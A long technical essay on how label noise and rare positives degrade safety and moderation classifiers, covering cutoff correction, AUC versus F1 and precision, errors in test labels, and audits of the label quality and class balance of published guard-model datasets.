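When positives are scarce, performance starts to decline earlier and the decline looks less abrupt. With the balanced set, performance stays roughly level until more than 40% of the labels are flipped. With the set that has 1% positives, there is almost no plateau, and performance falls by between 5 and 13 points for each additional tenth of the labels flipped.

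The two defects also do much more harm together than separately. Rarity lowers performance by about a third of a point on its own, and flipping 30% of the labels lowers it by less than a tenth of a point, but together they lower it by 23 points.

The inference depends on how many features the classifier has to learn from scratch. It also assumes symmetric noise, which mislabels many negatives when positives are rare. If annotators' only errors were missed positives, the gap would hardly shrink, and the decline would come almost entirely from having fewer positives to learn from.

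### What rarity does without label noise

Several models of imbalance have exact or nearly exact solutions, which show how rare positives affect performance when every label is correct. In most of these models, performance declines smoothly as the imbalance grows, and drops abruptly only when some quantity becomes infinite.

Mor and Carmon derive a formula for the linear models described earlier, which fit every training example. Let *s* be the strength of the signal, the same for both classes, and let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of positives and negatives. If the classifier has no adjustable constant that shifts all its scores, then

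recall = Φ( s√N₊ / √(1 + N₋/N₊) )

Adding negatives increases the denominator and so lowers recall. Mor and Carmon also derive the recall after adjusting the training penalty so that the small class gets a wider margin, meaning more distance between its examples and the boundary. It is Φ(s / √(1/N₊ + 1/N₋)). With 25 positives and *s* at 0.4, the formulas give:

| Negatives per positive | Recall without adjustment | Recall with adjustment |
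|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 73% | 97% |
| 100 | 58% | 98% |

Neither column contains a jump. After the adjustment, adding negatives improves recall slightly until it levels off at a ceiling set by the number of positives. That supports the inference above that the shortage of positives limits what the classifier can learn.

The same paper does contain a discontinuity. If ordinary training also fits the adjustable constant, any difference in class sizes, however small, reduces recall to zero when the number of features is infinite, which it never is in a real classifier.

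In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) found the same division between finite and infinite cases. In simulations with 100 examples and 200 features, the share of positives missed rose smoothly toward 100% as positives became rarer, while errors on negatives fell toward zero. To separate the classes perfectly in training, the classifier has to fit accidental details of the examples that lie on the wrong side, and more of these examples belong to the small class. In one larger simulation, where 15% of examples were positive, this fitting distorted the scores of more than half the positives.

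In the theory of Lyu and colleagues, sharp phases appear when the number of features grows without limit and positives become rarer at a matching pace. With a strong signal, the classifier finds nearly all the positives. With a moderate signal, it misses nearly all of them unless developers widen the margin for the positives. With a weak signal, no margin makes it better than guessing. Lyu and colleagues prove that changing the margin moves the cutoff but not the direction the classifier has learned.

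Under the formula of Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, doubling the number of negatives per positive lowers recall by at most about 18 points when *D* is 1.5.

### Deep networks under massive random noise

Linear models may be a poor guide to neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns but can also memorise errors. An early and widely noted paper, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), suggested that random label errors barely harm deep networks. It started with correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a network still recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct in that training set, compared with about 10 if every label had been random. On CIFAR-10, a larger network scored 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

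Accuracy generally fell gradually as the number of random labels increased, and it fell faster in simpler models. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, ended at 40% accuracy on the digits. Rolnick and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the worked example. They suggest that within each batch of training examples, the effects of random labels roughly cancel, while those of correct labels add up to a small but consistent signal.

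The data requirements in the digit experiments also closely match the Gaussian model. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase. Under the model's exchange rate, the signal falls from 1/11 to 1/51 of its clean strength, so the total should grow by a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.

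The experiment's conditions were much easier than those of ordinary annotation, however. It added random labels while keeping every correct one, whereas an annotator who mislabels an example also removes a correct label. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels did more harm than gaining wrong ones, which is a problem for a class that starts with few correct labels. The ten digits were also about equally common, and the noise never depended on the image.

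One of their results favours a threshold instead. When they biased the label errors toward particular wrong digits, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as likely as the correct one. Oyen and colleagues later formalised this pattern as a tipping point.

Later work limited the claim to errors spread evenly over the data. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) treats a trained network as a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its calculations and experiments show that networks resist scattered errors but deteriorate when errors are concentrated in one region.

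Voting among neighbours also explains why performance declines gradually with label noise when examples are scarce. Suppose all the neighbours of a message truly belong to its class and each label is wrong with the same probability. With five neighbours, the majority is right 94% of the time at 20% noise, 84% at 30% and 68% at 40%. With 101 neighbours, it is still right 98% of the time at 40%. A common kind of request has many near neighbours in a training set, while a rare kind of harm may have only a handful. If a message has five neighbours and annotators mislabel three of them, the majority is wrong, however accurate the other labels in the dataset are.

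*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that feature-dependent noise led to much lower accuracy on clean test data, although the network behaved similarly in training and on a validation set with the same kind of errors. Developers who checked only against their own noisy labels could therefore miss a decline, whether it was gradual or sudden.

### Smooth but steep

Accuracy can decline without a jump and still fall too fast for developers to react. In the worked example with d/n at 0.01, accuracy drops from 90% to 75% when label noise rises by 1.2 percentage points. Developers who checked 500 random labels to estimate a noise rate near 50% would know it only to within about 4 percentage points, so they couldn't tell from the estimate whether to expect 90% accuracy or 75%.

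Better models may bring safety classifiers closer to that situation. Suppose pretraining has already reduced the task with 1% positives from 1,000 features to 10 useful ones. Accuracy on each class is then about 97% with 30% of labels flipped, 96% with 40% and 89% with 45%, and it falls to 50% when the labels carry no information. Accuracy therefore plateaus and then collapses again, even though positives are rare. The number of features a modern language model effectively has to learn for a new kind of harm must be measured, because it can't be derived from the theory.

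Rarity can reduce performance just as abruptly. In Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué's formula, when the classes overlap heavily (*D* at 0.5), recall falls from 60% with equal classes to 13% with two negatives per positive. Loffredo and colleagues found that a large margin setting improves a linear classifier on balanced data but makes it extremely sensitive to imbalance. Its output was essentially random outside a narrow window around equal class sizes. Their curves are continuous, but a developer who trained at 50% and then at 30% positives would see performance collapse.

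Accuracy can also change steeply with the amount of clean data. Rolnick and colleagues describe a critical amount, above which accuracy quickly levels off. A team that moves to a rarer kind of harm could fall below that amount even if its annotators' error rate stays the same.

Even where accuracy declines gradually, precision can fall sharply if positives are rare in live traffic. In the example with 1,000 features and 1% positives, flipping 10% of the labels lowers accuracy on each class by only five points, from 97% to 92%. But the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags nearly triples, from 2.6% to 7.7%. If 1% of live traffic is harmful, precision falls from 27% to 11%.

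## The case that the cliff comes from the metric and the cutoff

Precision can fall by more than half while accuracy on each class falls by only a few points, so a steep drop in one measure doesn't prove that a classifier can no longer tell harmful content from harmless. Wrong labels may leave the ranking of messages intact, and performance may only seem to collapse because developers keep a cutoff that no longer suits the scores or use a measure that magnifies small changes.

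### Undoing a collapse by moving the cutoff

As shown earlier, class-dependent noise turns a message's true probability of being harmful, η, into an ideal score of (1 − *m* − *f*)η + *f*, which keeps messages in the same order as long as *m* + *f* is below 1. To flag the same messages as a classifier trained on clean labels with a cutoff of *t*, developers only have to put *t* through the same formula:

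new cutoff = (1 − m − f)t + f

When *t* is one half, this equals (1 − *m* + *f*)/2. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (Gish, Silovsky and colleagues, 2019) recommends training on the noisy labels as they are, then correcting the cutoff in this way.

Take again the ideal classifier with a 1% base rate, *D* at 4 and no false labels, whose recall dropped to zero once annotators missed half the positives:

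| Missed-positive rate (m) | AUC | F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 | Corrected cutoff | F1 at the corrected cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.998 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 45% | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.275 | 0.85 |
| 49% | 0.998 | 0.62 | 0.255 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.998 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.998 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The whole collapse comes from leaving the cutoff at 0.5.

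Gish and colleagues saw a milder version in simulations with small neural networks and two equally common classes. When the classes had different label error rates, keeping the cutoff at 0.5 reduced accuracy slightly at low noise and significantly at moderate noise. They also give a second formula, which treats label errors as a change in the proportions of the classes. The two formulas agree when the classes are equally common but not when positives are rare. In the running example (a 1% base rate, *m* at 20% and *f* at 1%), the first gives a cutoff of 0.41 and the second 0.64. The first is correct for an ideal classifier. The second accounts for how label errors change the size of the positive class but not how they change its contents, and in this example more than half of the labelled positives are harmless.

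Pfahler, Bunse and Morik (2021), in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification*, ran a much harder test with a truly rare class. They trained classifiers to pick out gamma rays in telescope recordings, where they expect gamma rays to make up 0.1% to 1% of events. The rest are mostly hadronic particles, and nobody can label the recordings by hand. They therefore labelled an event positive if it came from the patch of sky around the Crab Nebula, a source of gamma rays, and negative if it came from one of five other patches of the same size. Hadronic particles arrive from all directions, so about a sixth of them receive a positive label. If 1% of events are gamma rays, at least 94% of the positive labels are wrong. Yet random forests trained on these labels detected the nebula as clearly as a forest trained on 240,000 simulated events with correct labels.

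Conditions were unusually favourable in two ways that do not apply to labels from human annotators. A hadronic particle looks the same whichever patch it comes from, so the label errors are random within each class, and the false-label rate can be calculated in advance from the geometry of the patches.

Pfahler and colleagues also flipped the labels of 10% of the positives and 50% of the negatives in ten ordinary imbalanced datasets. They compared forests that differed mainly in their rule for choosing the cutoff. On a protein dataset, two of the rules gave an F1 of 0.79 and a third gave 0.34. On mammography data, the same three rules gave 0.57, 0.10 and 0.48. Someone who tried only the worst rule on each dataset might have concluded that the noise had ruined the classifier.

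### Why AUC survives wrong labels

AUC needs no cutoff, and it remains informative even when the test labels are wrong. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that AUC measured on noisy labels is a linear function of the true AUC:

noisy AUC = (1 − c − d) × true AUC + (c + d)/2

Here *c* is again the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and *d* is the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. The proof takes only a few lines. Draw one labelled positive and one labelled negative at random, and let *A* be the true AUC. Under class-dependent noise, a mislabelled example is a random member of its true class, which leaves four cases:

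| Labelled positive is really | Labelled negative is really | Probability of this pair | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − c)(1 − d) | A |
| negative | positive | cd | 1 − A |
| positive | positive | (1 − c)d | ½ |
| negative | negative | c(1 − d) | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives (1 − *c* − *d*)*A* + (*c* + *d*)/2.

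In the running example, *c* is 55.3% and *d* is 0.2%. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 would score 0.445 × 0.95 + 0.278, or 0.70, on the noisy labels. One with a true AUC of 0.90 would score 0.68. Both look mediocre, and the difference between them shrinks from 5 points to about 2, but the better classifier still scores higher. Developers who know *c* and *d* can reverse the formula to recover the true AUCs.

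The same equation holds with balanced error in place of AUC. The best cutoff for balanced error is the share of examples labelled positive (1.8% in the running example), so developers can find it without knowing any error rates. But this cutoff flags every message that is more likely than average to be harmful. With *D* at 4, it would catch 98% of harmful messages, and 70% of its alarms would be false.

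In experiments, the ranking got only slightly worse when Menon and colleagues trained neural networks after flipping the labels of 20% of positives and 40% of negatives. AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.951 on a spam dataset and from 0.991 to 0.988 on handwritten digits. On a third dataset, AUC fell only from 1.0000 to 0.9997, but balanced error rose from zero to 3.2%, almost entirely because of where the cutoff was placed.

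### Measures that magnify small changes

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 depends on how many scores fall on each side of the cutoff. If label errors push most positives from 0.6 to 0.4 and the negatives from 0.2 to 0.1, the order is unchanged but recall and F1 collapse. This probably explains much of why random forest's F1 fell so much further than its AUC in the software-defect data.

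Precision adds a dependence on the base rate:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would produce these results on 100,000 messages:

| Base rate (π) | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |

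The classifier separates the classes equally well in every row. If label noise in training doubled the classifier's false-positive rate to 2%, precision would fall by about 1 percentage point at a 50% base rate, but from 47.6% to 31% at a 1% base rate.

That fall matters in practice because reviewers who handle the alarms would see about twice as many false ones. The measure exaggerates how much the classifier has changed, but it accurately reflects their workload.

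Kulatilleke and Samarakoon (2022), in *Empirical study of Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation Metrics behavior*, isolated the effect of the measures by leaving out learning altogether. They generated 10,000 labels, flipped some of them to stand in for annotation errors, and scored the flipped labels against the originals. They repeated this with positives making up from 50% down to 0.01% of the data. All eight measures declined roughly in a straight line when the classes were balanced, but degraded clearly as positives became rarer. The expected values for two of the measures are easy to calculate:

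| Labels flipped | AUC at any base rate | F1 at 50% | F1 at 1% | F1 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

F1 alone can therefore produce a very steep fall, but the fall begins with the first errors. A plateau followed by a collapse needs another cause, such as scores that cross a fixed cutoff. The rarest setting in the simulation is hard to interpret because 0.01% of 10,000 is a single positive, so recall can only be 0 or 1. Kulatilleke and Samarakoon recommend reading F1 together with the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes, although they found no measure clearly best under extreme imbalance.

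AUC can also stay stable when a classifier gets worse. *Threshold optimization and random undersampling for imbalanced credit card data* (2023) used 284,807 card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent, and discarded legitimate ones from the training data until the classes were equal. The best AUC among five algorithms hardly changed, from 0.983 to 0.980, but the best AUPRC dropped from 0.859 to 0.738. The test data kept their original balance, so a change in base rate can't explain the drop. The classifiers now placed more legitimate transactions among the fraudulent ones at the very top of the ranking, and AUC gives little weight to that region.

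McDermott and colleagues show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. A safety team that chose models by AUPRC might therefore neglect harm in a language or community where harm is rarer.

### Errors in the test labels

Wrong test labels can lower the measured F1 even if the classifier never changes. Swapping labels and predictions doesn't change F1, so the last table also applies to a perfect classifier graded against flawed labels. At a 1% base rate, such a classifier scores an F1 of 0.66 if 1% of the test labels are wrong.

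False-positive rates suffer most when they are low. Some of the messages labelled negative are really harmful, and a good classifier flags most of them. Developers then count these correct detections as false alarms:

measured false-positive rate = (1 − d) × true false-positive rate + d × recall

When *d* is 0.2% and recall is 90%, a true false-alarm rate of 1% is measured as 1.2%, which is tolerable. But a true rate of 0.1% is measured as 0.28%, and one of 0.01% as 0.19%. Once the true rate is below *d*, the share of negatives that are mislabelled, most of the apparent false alarms are correct detections. A developer could cut real false alarms tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the measured rate would fall by only a third.

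Measured recall, by contrast, falls when harmless test messages are mislabeled as harmful. In the running example, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would appear to catch only 41% of harmful messages, because more than half of the test messages labeled harmful are actually harmless. An experiment that tests on a held-out part of a noisy dataset would therefore show recall falling sharply as label errors increase, whether or not the classifier itself got worse.

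Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, measured how much wrong labels distort the false-positive rate at Amazon's cloud business. Evidence that an account is fraudulent can arrive weeks after registration, so recent fraud is often labeled legitimate. At a cutoff where the true false-positive rate was 1%, the rate measured with the noisy labels was 2.9%. Where the true rate was 8%, the measured rate was 11.7%, a much smaller relative error. A team that trusted the 2.9% figure would raise the cutoff to bring the measured rate down to 1% and let more fraud through.

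Mislabelled positives distort the measured false positive rate less when positives are rare. Tittelfitz also relabelled 30% of the fraud in public datasets as legitimate. An actual false positive rate of 1% was measured as 1.6% where 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, but as about 1.1% where only 0.18% were, because the negatives contained too little mislabelled fraud to matter. The distortion is proportionally larger at stricter targets. In the second dataset, a classifier with 90% recall and an actual false positive rate of 0.1% would have a measured rate of about 0.15%.

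Letting the classifier clean its own test set by relabelling the negatives it scores highest hides its mistakes, because harmless accounts with high scores get relabelled as fraud. On Amazon's data, this gave an estimated false-positive rate of 0.0% when the true rate was 1%. Tittelfitz proves that, among cleaning methods that restore the right number of positives and make equally many errors, this one underestimates the false-positive rate the most. Using votes from an ensemble of weaker models worked almost perfectly on some public datasets but still gave an estimate of 0.2% on Amazon's.

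In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) defend the use of noisy labels for testing. They show that if annotators are right more than half the time on each class and a perfect classifier exists, the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels is also the most accurate on clean ones. They calculate that, with 99% probability, a test on 1,000 noisy examples will overstate a classifier's accuracy on noisy data by at most 4.8 percentage points. That bound is of little use when harm is rare. In the running example, a perfect classifier would agree with 98.8% of the noisy labels, only 0.6 points more than one that never flags anything.

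### When the ranking itself suffers

The argument so far assumes the ideal score, which takes unlimited data to learn. When data are limited, label noise makes messages harder to rank because it brings their scores closer together. With *m* and *f* both at 45%, two messages that are 90% and 80% likely to be harmful should score 0.54 and 0.53. Estimation errors of 0.01 can put them in the wrong order, and no choice of cutoff can correct that. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and 1% positives, flipping 30% of the labels lowers AUC from 0.997 to 0.82.

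*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* reports a loss of accuracy that the cutoff can hardly explain. The researchers trained a linear model to tell handwritten 6s from 7s, after removing ambiguous images, and flipped labels more often near the boundary between the digits. According to the paper's theorems, this kind of noise preserves both the ideal ranking and the cutoff of one half. Accuracy still fell from 99.6% with almost no flipped labels to 98.7% with 16% flipped, 94.5% with 30% and 82.6% with 39%. The decline grew steeper as more labels were flipped, but there was no visible cliff.

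A network can also lose the ranking by memorising wrong labels. Chen and colleagues describe a middle range of dataset sizes in which a network has enough examples to learn the general pattern but still fits every label, including the wrong ones. It then reproduces the annotators' error rates on new content. If annotators mislabel a quarter of the examples, the network's accuracy is about 75%. It approaches the ideal classifier only with far more data.

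Feature-dependent noise can reorder messages even with unlimited data. Suppose one message is 90% likely to be harmful but uses coded slang, and annotators miss 60% of such messages when they are harmful. Another is plainly worded and 50% likely to be harmful, and annotators miss only 10% of harmful messages like it. If annotators never label harmless messages as harmful, the first message should score 0.36 and the second 0.45, so any cutoff that catches the first also flags the second. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves that the ranking is preserved if errors are most common for the most ambiguous content and become rarer as content gets more clearly harmful or harmless. The gap between *m* and *f* must also not widen as content becomes more harmful. Coded slang violates the first condition because annotators often miss it even when the harm is clear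 to anyone who knows the code.

### Choosing the cutoff

Even when the ranking is intact, developers have to find the right cutoff. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves that noisy labels alone don't generally determine it. Even if developers know the true base rate, the labels identify the most accurate classifier only when there are two equally common classes. In the running example, 1.79% of labels are positive. That figure fits an *m* of 20% with an *f* of 1%, an *m* of 60% with an *f* of 1.4%, or an *m* of zero with an *f* of 0.8%. The corrected cutoffs would be 0.41, 0.21 and 0.50, respectively.

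The scores can narrow the choice, since an ideal score always lies between *f* and 1 − *m*. Menon and colleagues use this to estimate both rates from the highest and lowest scores, assuming that some content is certainly harmful and some certainly harmless. Because single extreme scores are unreliable, they suggest using the 99th and 1st percentiles instead. This fails for a rare class. At a 0.1% base rate, the message at the 99th percentile is probably harmless and scores close to *f*, so using its score would imply that annotators miss nearly every positive. One cutoff rule based on this approach failed on the protein dataset, with an F1 of only 0.34.

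How much not knowing the error rates slows learning depends on how many examples are clear-cut. According to *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces*, learning can be as fast as with clean labels if there are enough of them. But when harm is rare, clear-cut examples of harm are scarce almost by definition.

When noise is feature-dependent, often no single corrected cutoff works. Suppose a team wants to flag everything that is at least 10% likely to be harmful. If annotators mislabel 5% of both harmful and harmless items on one topic, and 30% of both on another, the right cutoffs are 0.14 for the first topic and 0.34 for the second.

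Setting the cutoff by its false-positive rate avoids the need to know *m* and *f*, but it requires trusted labels, and guard models can lose most of their recall when held to a 1% rate. If experts carefully label 10,000 random messages at a 1% base rate, they will find about 9,900 negatives and 100 positives. With that many negatives, a cutoff set for a 1% false-positive rate will have a true rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The 100 positives are enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about 6 points. At a base rate of 0.1%, the sample would contain about ten positives, too few to tell a recall of 90% from one of 70%.

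## How rare and how wrong the labels of safety classifiers are

Whether any of these collapses happens in practice depends on the data. Random errors become dangerous when annotators mislabel close to half of one class, or when false labels outnumber the correct ones in a rare class. The traffic a classifier screens and the examples it is trained on differ greatly in how close they come to either condition.

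### Harm in random traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier in 2022. Annotators gave at least one undesired label to 3.4% of messages drawn at random from production traffic. They labelled 1.49% of the messages as sexual content, 0.48% as violence, 0.17% as hate, 0.09% as self-harm and 0.03% as hate that threatens violence.

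The smallest of these figures may rest on very few messages. Each selection method in Markov and colleagues' experiment chose about 6,000 messages, so if the percentages come from that experiment, 0.03% is two messages. Elsewhere in the paper, they put self-harm at 0.04% and threatening hate at 0.017%, about half the figures above. The figures are also four years old. Still, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, which is between the paper's two figures for self-harm, although the definitions differ.

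These shares limit how often the annotators can have labelled harmless messages as harmful. If 0.17% of random messages carry a hate label, the false-label rate for hate can't be much above 0.17%, even if every one of those labels is wrong, so the 1% in the running example would be impossible here. But when positives are this rare, even a low rate can make many of the hate labels wrong. If annotators wrongly gave a hate label to one harmless message in 2,000, 29% of the hate labels would be wrong.

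### How selection changes the odds

Labelling random messages is a slow way to collect examples of hate, since 2,000 of them would yield about three. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what annotators label next. The team draws a large random batch of traffic, masks personal details and scores every message with the latest model. It then picks some messages with high scores in a category, some with scores near 0.5, where the model's predictions are least certain, and some at random, so that part of the data still resembles traffic. The team reweights these picks to keep them varied, sends them to annotators, retrains the model on the new labels and repeats the process.

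To measure the effect, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples and ran the loop three times, each time scoring 500,000 messages and choosing about 2,000. About 40% of the chosen messages were labeled undesired. The last two columns below use the contamination formula to show how many harmless messages in 10,000 annotators could mislabel before a tenth of the positive labels were wrong.

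| Category | Share of random picks | Share of active picks | Tolerable errors per 10,000, random | Tolerable errors per 10,000, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 4.8 | 110 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 1.7 | 32 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 0.9 | 19 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.3 | 7 |

With selection, annotators can make roughly 20 times as many false labels for the same contamination. Some of that advantage probably disappears, because the harmless messages selected are those with high or uncertain scores from the model, and many of them are likely to confuse people too. Selection also favours messages that the current model scores as likely to be harmful. If annotators keep missing one kind of harm, the model will learn to give it low scores, and such messages will then reach annotators mainly through the random picks.

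Markov and colleagues treat mislabelled data as unavoidable. They found that annotators given vague instructions had to rely on their own judgment and labelled inconsistently, so the team held regular sessions to settle borderline cases. Auditing random labels revealed little, because nearly all random messages are harmless and annotators agree about harmless messages. For each category, auditors instead checked ten examples labelled undesired, to catch false labels, and ten that the model scored above 50%, to catch missed positives.

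The team also trained models on each half of the data and compared their predictions with the labels in the other half. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of the mismatches were mislabelled, annotators labelled all the mismatches again. (That 30% is a trigger for relabelling, not an estimate of how many labels were wrong.)

Markov and colleagues had a language model write twice as many examples as they already had, and labelled each one by what the prompt had asked for, without checking that the text matched. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. They suspect that noisy data helps only when a team has few good labels to begin with.

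### Training sets are far more balanced than traffic

Most public guard datasets contain about as many positives as negatives. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents WildGuardTrain, a set of 86,759 items that other developers have since used to train their own guards. By the paper's counts, about 53% of the set's prompts are harmful. Language models generated most of the prompts for the dataset, and only 1,888 came from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers balanced those too, taking 944 harmful and 944 benign prompts.

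*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia that relies more on people. Annotators judged 29,048 examples and labeled 52% unsafe, 35% safe and 13% "Needs Caution", a label for ambiguous cases.

Neither dataset is close to imbalanced enough for contamination to rise sharply, but real traffic is much more imbalanced. Suppose a classifier learned ideal scores from a training set with 53% positives, and traffic differs only in that 3.4% of messages are harmful. A message with a score of 0.5 then has about a 3% chance of being harmful, and one with a score of 0.95 has about a 37% chance. Harmless messages flagged at these scores are errors caused by the cutoff, not by wrong labels.

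A dataset that is balanced overall can still contain few examples of a particular harm. Cyberattacks account for about 1,600, or 2%, of the roughly 75,000 synthetic items that Rao and colleagues break down by type of harm. Ghosh and colleagues found that the wider WildGuard collection represents child sexual abuse and suicide poorly. If annotators or labelling models make mistakes mainly on one such topic, the relevant number of positives is the few hundred or few thousand on that topic, not half the dataset.

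Classifiers that detect serious misuse in deployed products also learn from constructed data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers train on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about such content. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes both correct flags and false alarms, so it is not the base rate of misuse. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and the system caught it, 49 of every 50 flags would be false.

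Google trains its Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, on a wider mixture of data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the positives are attack prompts, either single requests or longer conversations. The negatives include harmless prompts that resemble attacks and a broad collection of unrelated material, such as user traffic with personal details removed, questions from capability tests and synthetic prompts written for other purposes. The researchers chose the cutoff by minimising a weighted sum of error rates that gave the most weight to false alarms on the unrelated material. Like balanced error, this sum doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can't be used to predict precision in live traffic.

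Ordinary traffic is an easy source of negatives, but using it unchecked means labeling any attacks it contains as negatives. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, 0.1% of these negatives are mislabeled. That hardly affects training, but in testing it can add up to 0.1 percentage points to the measured false-positive rate.

The newest of these systems gets all its labels from a language model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for the developer Reflection AI on more than a million labelled pieces of conversations between users and AI agents. The language model splits each conversation into requests, actions and explanations, then judges each piece by answering a fixed set of policy questions. Training gives the harmful and harmless classes equal total weight, however many pieces each contains, so the effective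 base rate is again 50%.

### How many labels are wrong

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest audit of safety data. It covers 11 sets of labels from five public sources, including online comments and conversations with chatbots. Its algorithm converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar texts and compares their labels. A "harmless" label is suspect if the most similar texts are labelled harmful. The algorithm flagged between 2% and 15% of the labels in each set, and 6.16% on average.

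The two worst results reflect how Zhu, Wang and colleagues prepared the data. The noisiest source, Anthropic's Harmless dataset, consists of pairs of conversations in which people marked the less harmful one. The researchers split each pair and labelled the less harmful conversation harmless and the other harmful, although both or neither may be harmful. They cut the long conversations in the second noisiest source into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. Without these two sources, the average falls to 4.5%.

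The split pairs are still useful as a real example of labels that carry no information. The researchers estimated that 49.8% of harmless conversations had a harmful label and 50.2% of harmful ones had a harmless label. These error rates add up to 100%, the point where learning becomes impossible. A classifier trained on these labels scored 49.7% accuracy on held-out labels of the same kind. This could happen even with careful annotators, because they were answering a different question from the one the classifier had to learn.

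The 6.16% is the share of labels that the algorithm flagged as possibly wrong, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. To check, Zhu, Wang and colleagues had their own annotators review 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments rated for toxicity. The annotators rejected the original label for only 415 of the flagged comments, so most of the flags were false alarms, but they also rejected it for 189 of the unflagged ones.

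The second number matters more, because the algorithm flagged only 4.8% of the dataset. Weighting the flagged and unflagged comments by their real shares of the dataset gives an error rate of about 20%. The algorithm would detect about 10% of the errors in the full dataset. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report 69%, but that is for a sample in which half the comments were flagged.

Their estimates of each class's error rate are also doubtful for this dataset. These estimates imply that 29.7% of harmless comments are labeled toxic, but only 14% of all comments are.

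Agreement between annotators also gives an estimate of the error rate. In WildGuard's human-labelled test set, agreement on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier was 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether a response was. For prompts, two annotators would therefore give the same answer about 78% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues report agreement of about 74%. If that figure is for a choice between safe and unsafe, and if annotators err independently, each annotator in these two projects is wrong 13% to 15% of the time, and a majority vote of three is wrong 4% to 6% of the time. The vote would be wrong more often if the same difficult messages mislead everyone.

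Labels from models are about as good as human labels on average. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human votes on 500 items and found that they agreed on 92% of labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful responses. Some of the disagreements will be errors in the human votes.

Rao and colleagues did not consider such an audit necessary for the 1,888 real prompts, which they labelled with OpenAI's moderation tool. In their own tests, that tool had an average F1 of 42% on five sets of prompts and 25% on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot. The small part of WildGuardTrain that most resembles real traffic may therefore have some of the dataset's worst labels. Such details are easily lost when others reuse a dataset. For example, in *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on WildGuardTrain and described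 the dataset's labels as human-annotated.

### Mistakes and disagreements about policy

Some of these errors are debatable labels rather than clear mistakes. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed cases where their guard disagreed with the labels in five test sets, and found many labels that they considered wrong or debatable. They did not count these labels, and developers who review only their own model's apparent errors are likely to judge it generously. Their examples are useful because they distinguish problems that an error rate combines.

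Some labels are simply mistakes. In one test set, a request to find a hit man is labeled safe, and in another, a question about how to "wipe out the competition" is labeled unsafe. Both labels are wrong under any reasonable policy, so they are label noise in the ordinary sense, and careful annotators could correct them.

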